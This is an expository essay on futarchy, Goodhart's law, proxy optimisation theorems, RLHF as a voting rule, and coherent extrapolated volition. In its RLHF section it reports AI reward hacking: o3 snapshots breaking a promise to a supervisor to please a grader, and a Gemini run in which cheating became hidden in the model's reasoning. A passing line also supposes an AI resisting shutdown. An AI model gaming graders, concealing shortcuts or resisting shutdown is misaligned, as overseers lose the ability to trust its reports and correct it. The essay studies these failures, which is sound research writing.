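Hanson has tried to find out what voters would ask a futarchy to maximise. *Seek What Outcomes Via Futarchy?* reports the results of 25 polls he had run on the social network X by early October 2025, in which people set priorities among 32 possible outcomes. Respondents gave the highest priority to protecting freedoms. The median respondent chose to discount the future by 2.1% a year, so a benefit a century away would count for about an eighth as much as the same benefit today. Response rates were unusually low, and people who answer an economist's polls on X are not a representative sample of any nation. Hanson says the polls offer only a glimpse of what people would choose.

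He had hoped futarchy might counter what he calls cultural drift, in which a civilisation's values change in ways that eventually cause it to decline. But respondents ranked population and fertility 19th and 20th out of 32, and he concluded that a discount rate of 2.1% was too high to prompt much effort to prevent a collapse.

He also counted seven of the 32 outcomes as plausible means to others on the list. Futarchy is supposed to leave the choice of means to the market. If voters write a favourite policy into the measure, traders have to count it as a gain even when they know it does not work.

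In *What Do Humans Want?*, Hanson describes a related set of polls that asked people to rank 16 goals for units of different sizes, from themselves at that moment up to all creatures everywhere. Liberty ranked far above every other goal for the nation, while happiness ranked highest for close associates and meaning for a person's own lifetime. Five quite different goals had an average priority at least 70% as high as the top goal's, which Hanson took as a sign that people do not know their goals very well. He also suspected them of self-deception, because respect and pleasure, which many scholars consider powerful motives, came last. If he is right, a vote on values would produce a measure of what people like to think they want.

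Giving freedom the largest weight in the index also protects it only partly, because large enough gains in other items can outweigh a loss of freedom. If traders expected a law to slightly reduce religious freedom but raise the total by making the country much richer, the law would pass. To protect dissenters, representatives would have to place a right outside the index, where such gains could not override it.

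A quarter-century after inventing futarchy, Hanson suggested a different kind of measure. In *Futarchy Futurism* he imagines a government of the whole world, or much of it, that adopts futarchy with a "sacred" goal, one that many people revere and that statisticians can express as a long-term outcome. The most popular candidate in his earlier polls was the date when a million people live in space. A collapsing civilisation could not reach such a goal, so a government pursuing it would have to prevent collapse.

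In *Prioritizing Concrete Proposals* he compares this idea with 15 other possible futures. Poll respondents had rated it the least likely of the 16, but he still puts much of his hope in it. He argues that it is a definite proposal that somebody could adopt, and that he can explain how it would work. An authoritarian government that promised to pursue the same goal might not act on its promise.

A sacred goal would be hard to fake, since it is easy to check whether a million people live in space. But it leaves out nearly everything that ordinary people care about. Futarchy would adopt heavy taxes, forced labour and cramped orbital barracks if the market predicted that they would help reach the goal sooner. A reader of *Futarchy Futurism* raised another difficulty in a comment about the goal of stopping global warming. People want to stop warming because of the harm they expect from it, so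 stopping it is a means, and futarchy would usually leave the market to judge whether a means serves people's real ends.

### Goodhart's law and Hanson's reply

Writing about control of the money supply in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a reliable statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to steer the economy. The broader, popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

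A regressional effect comes from noise in the measure. If a province's reported growth is its real performance plus luck, the provinces with the best figures tend to have had good luck as well as good performance. Where performance and luck vary equally, a province that reports growth four points above the average is likely to be only two points above it in real performance. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it is mild, because the provinces with the best figures still tend to be the better ones.

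In an extremal effect, the measure moves into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Extra income buys food and medicine in a poor country, but each further dollar may not do as much for health in a rich one. A causal effect occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for, as when a teacher alters her pupils' grades. Adversarial effects involve other people with their own aims, such as the Chinese firms that padded their revenues. The four often occur together, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that all of them grow as the optimisation becomes more powerful.

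Suri objected that futarchy would build Goodhart's law into the core of government. Suppose the national index includes happiness, which statisticians measure by survey, and someone proposes paying people to give cheerful answers. Traders would correctly predict that the index would rise, so the proposal would become law. More accurate forecasts would make such laws more likely to pass.

Hanson replies that in every system, some measure determines who wins. In a democracy, that measure is votes, and politicians already go to great lengths to win them. A critic of futarchy therefore has to show that an official index would be a worse target than votes, and it might well be a better one. Politicians can win votes with a popular tax cut just before an election, but an index for 2040 would not reward them for it.

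He is right that every government has some measure, but measures differ in how easily they change when someone exploits them. Voters do not have to say in advance what they will reward. A person who notices that her hospital has got worse can vote against the government, even if no statistician thought to measure the change. Representatives would have to amend an index before it counted what she noticed. If they can amend it freely, traders who buy a contract for 2040 are partly betting on what a future parliament will choose to count, and a government can rescue a failing policy by redefining success. If they cannot amend it, the index keeps rewarding whatever tricks people have found. Futarchy would also put more optimisation pressure on the index, because it would invite everyone in the country to search for laws that raise it.

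Suri also asked whether people could agree on one value. Hanson answered that, according to standard decision theory, anyone who wants to act consistently must combine all her values into a single score. But that standard applies to one agent's choices. A society of people with different values can act without meeting it, as parliaments do when they pass budgets without ranking every goal.

### What happens to the things a measure leaves out

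In 2020 the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built a mathematical model to find out when the tendency described by Goodhart's law must do harm. They had AI systems in mind, but the model applies equally to a government guided by an index. The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, reproduces their central theorem and corrects the conclusion they drew from it.

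The model describes the state of the world by n numbers, which Neth calls features, such as a person's well-being or the amount of beauty in the world. True value, u, depends on all n features. The proxy, û, depends on only k of them, where k is smaller than n, and the rest are unmentioned. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if its cost satisfies c(s) ≤ 0, and each feature has a lower bound. True value, the proxy and the cost all increase continuously with each feature they depend on. Optimisation is a sequence of possible states in which the proxy approaches the highest level it can reach.

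By the theorem, if this series settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its lower bound there. The proof is by contradiction. If some unmentioned feature were still above its bound, the optimiser could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, which does not depend on it. That would free resources to increase a feature that the proxy does include, and the proxy would rise. The proxy would therefore not have been at its highest level, and the series would not have settled.

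Neth gives the example of a university department that measures its success by the number of papers it publishes. At first, the number of papers and the quality of research may rise together. But time is limited and the count doesn't measure originality or importance, so the department ends up publishing many versions of the same paper.

A country that pursues GDP fits the model less well. The proof assumes that everything the proxy leaves out uses up resources that could have gone to the proxy. Health uses up resources, but healthy workers also produce more, so a government that cared only about GDP would keep most workers fairly healthy. This may partly explain why growth has gone with longer lives and lower infant mortality, a link the UN's expert group acknowledges. The theorem applies better to goods that add little to output, such as leisure or the care of people who will never work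 again.

### When the loss outweighs the gain

Driving a feature to its minimum does harm only if the feature matters, so we can conclude that proxies are dangerous only if we also assume that the unmentioned features matter enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expressed this assumption as a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of true value, the set of states that reach that level within the budget is closed and bounded, even when the features' lower bounds are ignored. Roughly, nobody can keep reducing one feature forever and make up for it with another, because eventually either true value falls below the chosen level or the budget runs out. Under this condition, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any proxy can push true value below any given level, provided that the lower bound of some unmentioned feature is low enough.

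Neth makes two objections and illustrates the more important one with a small example. In it, true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Only happiness is easy to measure, so the proxy is x. Neither x nor y can fall below zero, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. An optimiser that maximises only x reduces y to zero. Then 2^y is 1 and 2^x can be 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

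The table follows an optimiser that starts with both features at 3 and gives up beauty only when it has to.

| Happiness x (the proxy) | Beauty y | True value x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True value rises at first, because some resources were idle, and then falls well below its starting level. Gaining the last quarter point of happiness lowers beauty by two points.

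If the optimiser starts instead with both features at 2, true value rises from 4 and still ends at about 4.25, even though the proxy is just as incomplete and Compactness holds in both cases. True value rises because beauty has a lower bound. If beauty could fall to −5, the same process would end with a true value of about −0.7. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result is therefore about what would happen if things could get bad enough, and does not establish that optimisation makes anything worse in a given case.

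Neth's other objection is that Compactness excludes too much. Compactness fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If true value is rescaled to run only from 0 to 1, with every state in the same order as before, Compactness no longer holds, even though maximising happiness still destroys all the beauty and ends far from the best state.

He proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that in every possible state with the highest true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. Together with the theorem, this means maximising the proxy never produces the best possible world. The condition holds in the example because the best state contains plenty of beauty. But even with the theorem, the condition does not imply that maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing.

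Actual Balance is a stricter condition on the starting point. It requires that some feature the proxy leaves out is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. When the condition holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves the world worse than it was. It holds if the world starts at 3 and 3, because the present is then worth 6 and no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails from a start of 2 and 2, where the present is worth only 4.

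Both conditions also assume less about value than Compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, while Actual Balance needs only a ranking from better to worse, which can leave some pairs of states unranked. A pluralist who thinks that liberty and health have no common scale can therefore accept Neth's argument, as long as she agrees that a country with no liberty would be worse than her own.

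Applied to GDP, the example suggests that a single-minded pursuit of growth is easier to defend in a poor country than in a rich one. A country with little of anything may gain on balance even if growth destroys some good things, but one that already has clean air, free time and close communities has more to lose. But Neth's result holds only in the long run and doesn't show how soon the decline begins. It also doesn't account for uncertainty or for people who game the proxy for their own ends.

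### Stopping and other remedies

Governments could pay to find out what they really value instead of relying on a proxy. Neth values this information at the difference in value between the best possible state and the state the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the example. Better measurement is worth paying for if it costs less than that. A society may be unable to get it however much it spends, because some features are hard to measure and people disagree about how much each one counts.

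Some decision theorists would say that nobody needs to write a value function down, because an agent with consistent preferences, such as one who prefers A to C whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, already acts as if she were maximising some function. Neth replies that the function could be a bad one, since an AI system could have perfectly consistent preferences and kill everyone. The same reply counts against Hanson's appeal to decision theory, since a government that maximised a bad index would also be consistent.

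A more practical remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a changing proxy can lead to the best possible state if it always includes the features that currently add the most and the least true value per unit of resources. The optimiser then takes resources only from where they do little good. But someone has to be able to measure every feature and its effect on true value, and to hold the features outside the proxy fixed in the meantime. As Neth observes, anybody who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The proof also relies on compactness, which is a flawed assumption. Using many proxies at once, as the UN's dashboard does, leaves less out but still omits what nobody can measure.

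Neth thinks most highly of a modest strategy, which is to optimise the best available proxy, stop when things get worse, then look for a better proxy and start again. This only requires noticing whether true value is rising or falling, not measuring it. In the table, an optimiser that stopped at the first sign of decline would finish at 6.58, very close to the best possible 6.64. One that started from 2 and 2 would climb to 6 before stopping, but would fall back to 4.25 if it continued to the end.

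The main difficulty is noticing the decline in time. If the signs appeared late, the optimiser in the table might already have reached 5.17. Some harms also build slowly. Chinese local governments could report good growth for years while their debts piled up. When life does get worse, the cause may be a drought or a foreign war, and stopping a useful policy would then add to the damage. An AI system might also not let people switch it off.

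Ceasing to optimise the proxy still seems the most promising remedy for governments, because people usually notice when their own lives get worse, and in a democracy they can complain and vote. Neth adds that legal or institutional reasons may keep a government optimising a proxy after it has begun to fail. Futarchy would be especially vulnerable to this, since its basic rule is to pass any law that traders in the market expect to raise the index. Elected representatives could stop this only by changing the index, and they would have to do so while every official figure was still improving.

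## Training AI on people's ratings

Under futarchy, representatives would have to write down what they wanted the government to maximise. Developers of language models can skip that step, because reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives the score to maximise from people's choices between answers. The method suits goals that nobody can state precisely, because people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues make this point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of research on RLHF as a form of voting.

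### From paired comparisons to a score

Suppose a user asks a language model whether to lend money to a brother who never repaid the last loan. The developer has the model write two answers, one advising caution and one advising generosity, and a rater picks the better one. Other raters do the same for many other prompts.

The developer then trains a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y). The usual formula comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. They assumed that the chance of someone preferring y to another answer z depends only on the gap between the two scores:

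P(y preferred to z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen by a rater. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

In the last stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, so they maximise the average score minus 1/β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's answer probabilities differ from the original model's. If this training worked perfectly, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the answer's score. A larger β therefore means more optimisation pressure.

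The formula doesn't record who made each choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that it treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as random errors about a single right answer. This is reasonable when raters are judging which of two summaries is more accurate. But suppose 60% of raters prefer caution about the loan and 40% prefer generosity, because they differ about what people owe their families. The reward model scores caution higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. If the original model gave each answer half the time, the trained model advises caution 60% of the time when β is 1, and 98% of the time when β is 10. Researchers call this narrowing "preference collapse."

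The developer has in effect adopted a rule for combining raters' judgments, and the result is a goal that nobody wrote or knowingly voted on. The reward model also has to score answers to prompts that no rater saw, and most of the people affected by the goal had no part in setting it.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

The reward model's score is a proxy for the rater's approval, which is itself a proxy for a good answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem gave a general reason to expect such proxies to fail. But to see when one fails, an experimenter has to keep measuring what it stands for, which requires expensive human judgments.

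Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton avoided this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023) by using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human rater to compare pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model. The scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the score from the gold model rose, levelled off and then fell.

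Simple formulas fit the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. When the system wrote several answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, its gain in gold score was roughly d(a − bd), where a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. Under reinforcement learning, the gain was closer to d(a − b log d). Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, still cite this work for how proxy and true scores diverge under optimization. But the gold scores also came from a model, so the curves don't measure any gap between what human raters approve of and what is good for them.

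Newer experiments use graders to examine what goals a model learns. A grader is any automated process that scores a model's output, such as a reward model. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the developers' aims behaves exactly like one that pursues the grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

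The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. In 14 coding tests, later snapshots also tended to use the style the grader supposedly rewarded, such as a type of quotation mark, more often than earlier ones did. Training changed the results relatively little when the documents contrasted users with developers instead, so the models had not simply become more suggestible.

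These snapshots were unfinished products, graded by automated checks rather than human raters. The result is still relevant to RLHF, which also trains a model against a grader. Developers would normally respond to a bad proxy by adding training tasks where the proxy and the real goal differ. Højmark and colleagues doubt this would be enough here, because a model that predicts its grader well earns high rewards on the new tasks too.

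Punishing the visible signs of cheating can also make matters worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it makes before answering. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who counted only the mentions of cheating would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant. The run with the misapplied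 penalty was small and was not part of any product.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is welcome, but we would also expect a low rate of cheating on a test from a model that had become better at recognising what the test rewards.

### Majorities that go in circles

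Even if nobody could game a reward model, the people whose ratings train it would still disagree. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, which social choice theorists call a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can match majorities that form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A would have to score higher than itself. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, ties aside, a reward model can agree with the majority on every pair if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

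Dong and colleagues show the conflict in the Bradley-Terry formula. To predict that two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, the reward model must score A higher than B by ln 2, or about 0.69 points. It must also score B above C and C above A by the same amount. These three gaps would add up to 2.08, but the gaps between scores around any cycle always add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on each pair.

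Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule for combining the rankings of a finite number of people into one consistent ranking of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must work for every possible combination of individual rankings. If everyone prefers X to Y, it must rank X above Y. Its ranking of X and Y must depend only on how people rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. And there must be no dictator, a person whose every preference becomes society's.

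Voting on each pair separately satisfies unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but it can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. A reward model gives every answer a number, so it always produces a ranking and must violate one of the other conditions.

### The vote inside the reward model

Independence is the condition that usually fails, because Bradley-Terry training amounts to a voting method called the Borda count. With three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her third, and the option with the most points wins.

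Suppose that the reward model can give each answer any score, and that the data contain every pair of answers equally often. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each answer's predicted share of wins against the others equals its actual share, because if the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score means a larger predicted share, so the scores rank answers by how often they win. This is the same ranking that the Borda count gives, since an answer's Borda count is its average share of wins on a different scale. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had the key equation in 1929, and Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2024.

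Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A gets two points from each of the first three raters, for a total of six. B gets one point from each of those three and two from each of the other two, for a total of seven. C gets two points in total. B wins, although three of the five raters prefer A to B. If the developer removes C and runs the count again, A beats B by three points to two. No rater has changed her mind about A and B, so the count violates independence.

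Bradley-Terry training does the same. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The reward model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do. If the original model gave the three answers equally often and β is 10, the trained model gives answer B about 95% of the time.

In a real system, C might be a slightly clumsier version of B. Every rater would then rank C directly below B, and B would win because of the points it gains in comparisons with C. A language model can produce any number of paraphrases, so the winner may depend on which ones it happened to write. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that counts comparisons less when an answer has many close neighbours. A developer who adopts it has to decide what makes two answers close, which is partly a judgment about which differences matter.

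B is arguably a reasonable choice, because two raters rank A last and nobody ranks B last. A Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers with passionate supporters and opponents, and many people would want the same from a chatbot. Critics reply that the method rewards bland answers. Developers who use the standard formula are siding with the Borda count, even if they don't realise it.

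Developers can also switch from one voting rule to another without noticing. Many have several raters judge each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice, which looks like a way to remove noise from the data. Halpern and colleagues explain that training on these labels ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win, a method called the Copeland rule. A beats both B and C, so A now comes first.

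### The case for a weighted sum

Borda and Copeland use only people's rankings. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave the strongest argument for adding up utilities instead. He assumed that each person chooses between gambles according to the standard axioms of decision theory, so she prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility under some utility function. He assumed the same of society, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individuals' utilities, w1u1 + ... + wnun, plus a constant.

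The argument is powerful because it assumes little. Anyone who rejects the weighted sum has to give up one of the assumptions, for example by accepting that society may choose inconsistently under risk, or may prefer one gamble to another when no individual does. The theorem doesn't conflict with Arrow's, because it uses information about how strongly each person prefers one outcome to another, which Arrow excluded.

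But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person's utility should get. A utility function has no natural unit, so "equal weights" means nothing until someone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Arrow held that such comparisons are meaningless. Economists who disagree still need evidence from outside the theorem about whose preference is stronger.

Suppose each of the five raters has utilities that run from 0 for her worst answer to 1 for her best. If the three who put A first value B at 0.9, and the two who put B first value A at 0, the totals are 3 for A and 4.7 for B. If the first three value B at only 0.1, B's total falls to 2.3 and A has the higher total. The rankings are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from comparisons alone which answer has the higher total. The 0-to-1 scale is also debatable, because it assumes that everyone has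 the same amount at stake.

Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises for almost any realistic link between people's utilities and their choices, even with only two answers. If each rater makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares looks the same as one that is evenly and bitterly divided. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover how many people hold each set of preferences. How long raters take to decide may also indicate how much they care. With such data, a developer could also choose other social welfare functions. For example, one answer might give everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks the first answer higher.

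### Choosing the rule on purpose

Developers could choose a voting rule and design the training to match it. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) does this through the loss function, the formula that penalises a reward model for wrong predictions. The paper pairs common loss functions with the voting rules they imply, and adds new loss functions that approximate the Copeland rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons. Since no rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, the developer still has to choose which condition to give up.

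Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, doesn't use scores. A language model competes against other versions of itself to write the answer that more raters would prefer, and training looks for a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In the three-person cycle, that strategy is to give each answer a third of the time, so the disagreement stays visible in the model's answers.

Halpern and colleagues also report a result in favour of Nash learning. They compare the best possible welfare with the welfare each method achieves in the worst case. The ratio between the two depends on η, which measures how sharply raters' choices respond to differences in utility. When η is large, the ratio for standard reward learning is at least proportional to η and possibly as large as η². For Nash learning it is at most about η/2, and no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can guarantee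 a lower ratio.

Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning preserves minority preferences, but it does so only when no answer beats every other by a majority. Among the five raters, A beats both other answers, so a fully trained system would always answer A, which two of the five like least. The Borda count, despite its supposed flaws, would have chosen the answer those two like most.

People may also lie about their preferences if it helps them. Under the Borda count, the three raters who prefer A could claim to rank C second and B last. A would then score 6, C 5 and B 4, so A would win. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) look for rules that give people no reason to lie. One is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and follows her preferences, so the five raters would get A 60% of the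 time and B 40%. Another takes a separate vote on each decision between two options. Both rules also follow any preference that everyone shares. The researchers prove that a single trained model can reproduce the average effects of a random dictatorship.

Their main result concerns a planner who wants to maximise total welfare within limits on harm. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. They summarise an AI system by its impact, a list of numbers that records how much of each feature its decisions deliver compared with tossing a coin. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives that person's gain or loss. Maximising total welfare then becomes a linear problem of the kind Kantorovich solved for factories, with the limits on harm as constraints.

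Suppose a system makes the same decision repeatedly, and choosing the first option over the second raises Ann's utility by 3 units and lowers Ben's by 2. Compared with a coin toss, always choosing the first option leaves Ann 1.5 better off and Ben 1 worse off, a net gain of 0.5. If the planner rules that nobody may lose more than 0.5, the system can choose the first option at most 75% of the time. At that rate Ann gains 0.75 and Ben loses 0.5, so the limit gives a dissenter like Ben some protection but halves the net gain to 0.25.

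Wojtowicz and colleagues use real people's preferences to illustrate who gains and who loses under such rules in four domains: who should receive a donated kidney, how a charity should distribute food, which of two chatbot answers is better, and whom a runaway trolley should hit. In each domain, the welfare figures depend on comparing utilities between people. Their model infers utilities from choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the only sign of a strong preference is choosing consistently, so consistency in effect serves as Harsanyi's missing unit. A careful rater who always chooses the same way would seem to care more than a hurried one who sometimes slips, and an unadjusted sum would give the careful rater more influence.

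### When every rater agrees and the reward model does not

Arrow's unanimity condition requires that if all raters prefer one answer to another, the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. The Borda result guarantees this only if the model can score each answer separately. A real reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters so that it can judge answers it has never seen, which means that changing one score changes others.

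*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong. A reward model scores answers by a weighted sum of just two features, detail and honesty. Its only rater cares twice as much about honesty as about detail. There are three answers. The first is much more detailed than the others, the second is plain, and the third is very slightly less detailed and very slightly more honest than the second. The rater prefers the third answer to the second.

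If the size of the weights is limited, the best fit puts almost all the weight on detail. This clearly separates the detailed answer from the other two, which improves two of the three predictions. Weight on honesty would mainly help with the tiny difference between the other two answers. The trained reward model therefore ranks the plain answer above the third, even though its only rater preferred the third. With several raters, no explicit limit is needed, because disagreement among them already penalises large weights.

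Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the error can also occur in more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree, and neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of two or more units, given a suitable limit on their parameters. This result also qualifies the table in An and colleagues' paper, which lists the standard loss function as respecting unanimity. It does so when scores are unrestricted, but not with every reward model that has to generalise.

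They suggest changing the data instead. For reward models that use a weighted sum, they prove under idealised conditions that unanimity is restored if the compared answers differ equally in every direction and by equal amounts. The model then ranks one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it. The training data in the example didn't meet this condition, because two of the three comparisons were mostly about detail. Even with perfectly balanced data, a reward model can contradict majority preferences that contain no cycle. These proofs show that simple models can make errors, but not how often large reward models make them. The proofs apply equally when the "voters" are written principles such as helpfulness and honesty, so a model's training could favour an answer that is worse by every principle its developers chose.

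### How far the impossibility results reach

Arrow's theorem applies only partly to AI. It concerns rules that must handle every possible combination of rankings, and real opinions are often more orderly. If answers about the loan run from very cautious to very generous, and each rater prefers answers closer to her own position, majority voting produces no cycles. The theorem also doesn't cover choices between only two options, such as each decision in the voting rule that Wojtowicz and colleagues propose. It leaves out the strength of preferences, which developers could try to measure. Finally, it concerns rules that produce a full ranking, whereas an AI system only has to produce a response, and it can vary its responses or give different people different ones. An ordinary reward model does produce a full ranking, so the theorem applies most directly to that part of RLHF, which defines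 the goal.

The theorem also assumes a fixed list of options, but a language model can write endlessly many answers, and its reward model doesn't distinguish all of them. Dong and colleagues study the consequences. If a reward model measures only the length of an answer, it gives two equally long answers the same score, so it can't represent a preference between them. If it measures more features, it can represent that preference, but it may also have to handle a cycle of preferences that it couldn't detect before.

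They prove that a reward model's avoidable prediction error is exactly the sum of the loss from distinctions it misses and the loss from disagreements that no score can fit. Under a mild assumption, adding features lowers the minimum of the first loss and tends to raise the minimum of the second. In experiments with people's ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail. A developer who stops there gets better predictions, partly because the reward model leaves out some of what people disagree about.

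Liu and colleagues prove that cycles quickly become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With at least three raters and n answers, the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − c1·e^(−c2·n), where c1 and c2 are positive constants. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as being about a growing number of raters, and that claim is a common reason for pessimism.

Adding raters does not have the same effect. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the proportions of raters holding each of the six possible rankings of three answers. Only about 6% of the draws produced a cycle, regardless of how many raters the proportions represented. More raters can even make cycles rarer. Part of the theorem uses the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight and people tend to rank heavier answers higher. If three answers have weights of 3, 2 and 1, a random person prefers the first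 to the second with probability 60%, the second to the third with probability 67%, and the first to the third with probability 75%. As the number of raters grows, the shares of raters with these preferences approach these probabilities, which give majorities without a cycle.

The theorem also makes strong assumptions about the raters. Each rater ranks all the answers, and the rankings are drawn independently, either completely at random or from a Luce model whose weights stay within fixed limits. Those limits prevent any answer from being overwhelmingly better than another, which is plausible for a thousand versions of the same advice but not for a mixture of correct and incorrect solutions to a sum. A cycle may also be harmless. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, so the best answer is clear even though no score can match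 every majority.

A more worrying result from the same paper is that such a clear winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers, n, grows. With three raters, its probability shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. But this depends on the same assumptions, and most of the extra answers a language model writes are variations on a few themes. If no answer wins among a thousand, the raters may disagree about the wording while agreeing on the advice.

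## Coherent extrapolated volition: computing what humanity would want

A reward model learns from the answers people choose today, including ones they would regret choosing if they knew more. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed that a superintelligence should act on the choices people would make if they were better informed and wiser, where those choices agree. He called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

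*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B.

It is hard to say what a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers would want from a superintelligence. He would need years of education before he could answer, and chance events along the way could lead him to different answers. But he already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is an attempt to find such wishes for everyone alive and act on them.

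### The conditions

The first condition, that people knew more, deals with factual mistakes like Fred's. The second, that they thought faster, deals with poor reasoning. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.

Yudkowsky would also extrapolate what people would want if they were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts others. An AI system that could read Fred's mind might find that his real motive is hatred, but that he believes hatred never justifies killing. It might also predict that this belief will grow stronger over the years. If Fred hated Steve less, his plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

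The system should then predict how people would influence one another if they had "grown up farther together". A person who did all her thinking alone would miss the arguments and company that help make people kinder.

Finally, people's wishes apply to the procedure itself. The system ignores any desire that the person who has it would want ignored, and it rewrites or replaces itself if people would want that. The programmers therefore only need a first version good enough to work out what should come next, which might be a different AI system, a legislature or a constitution.

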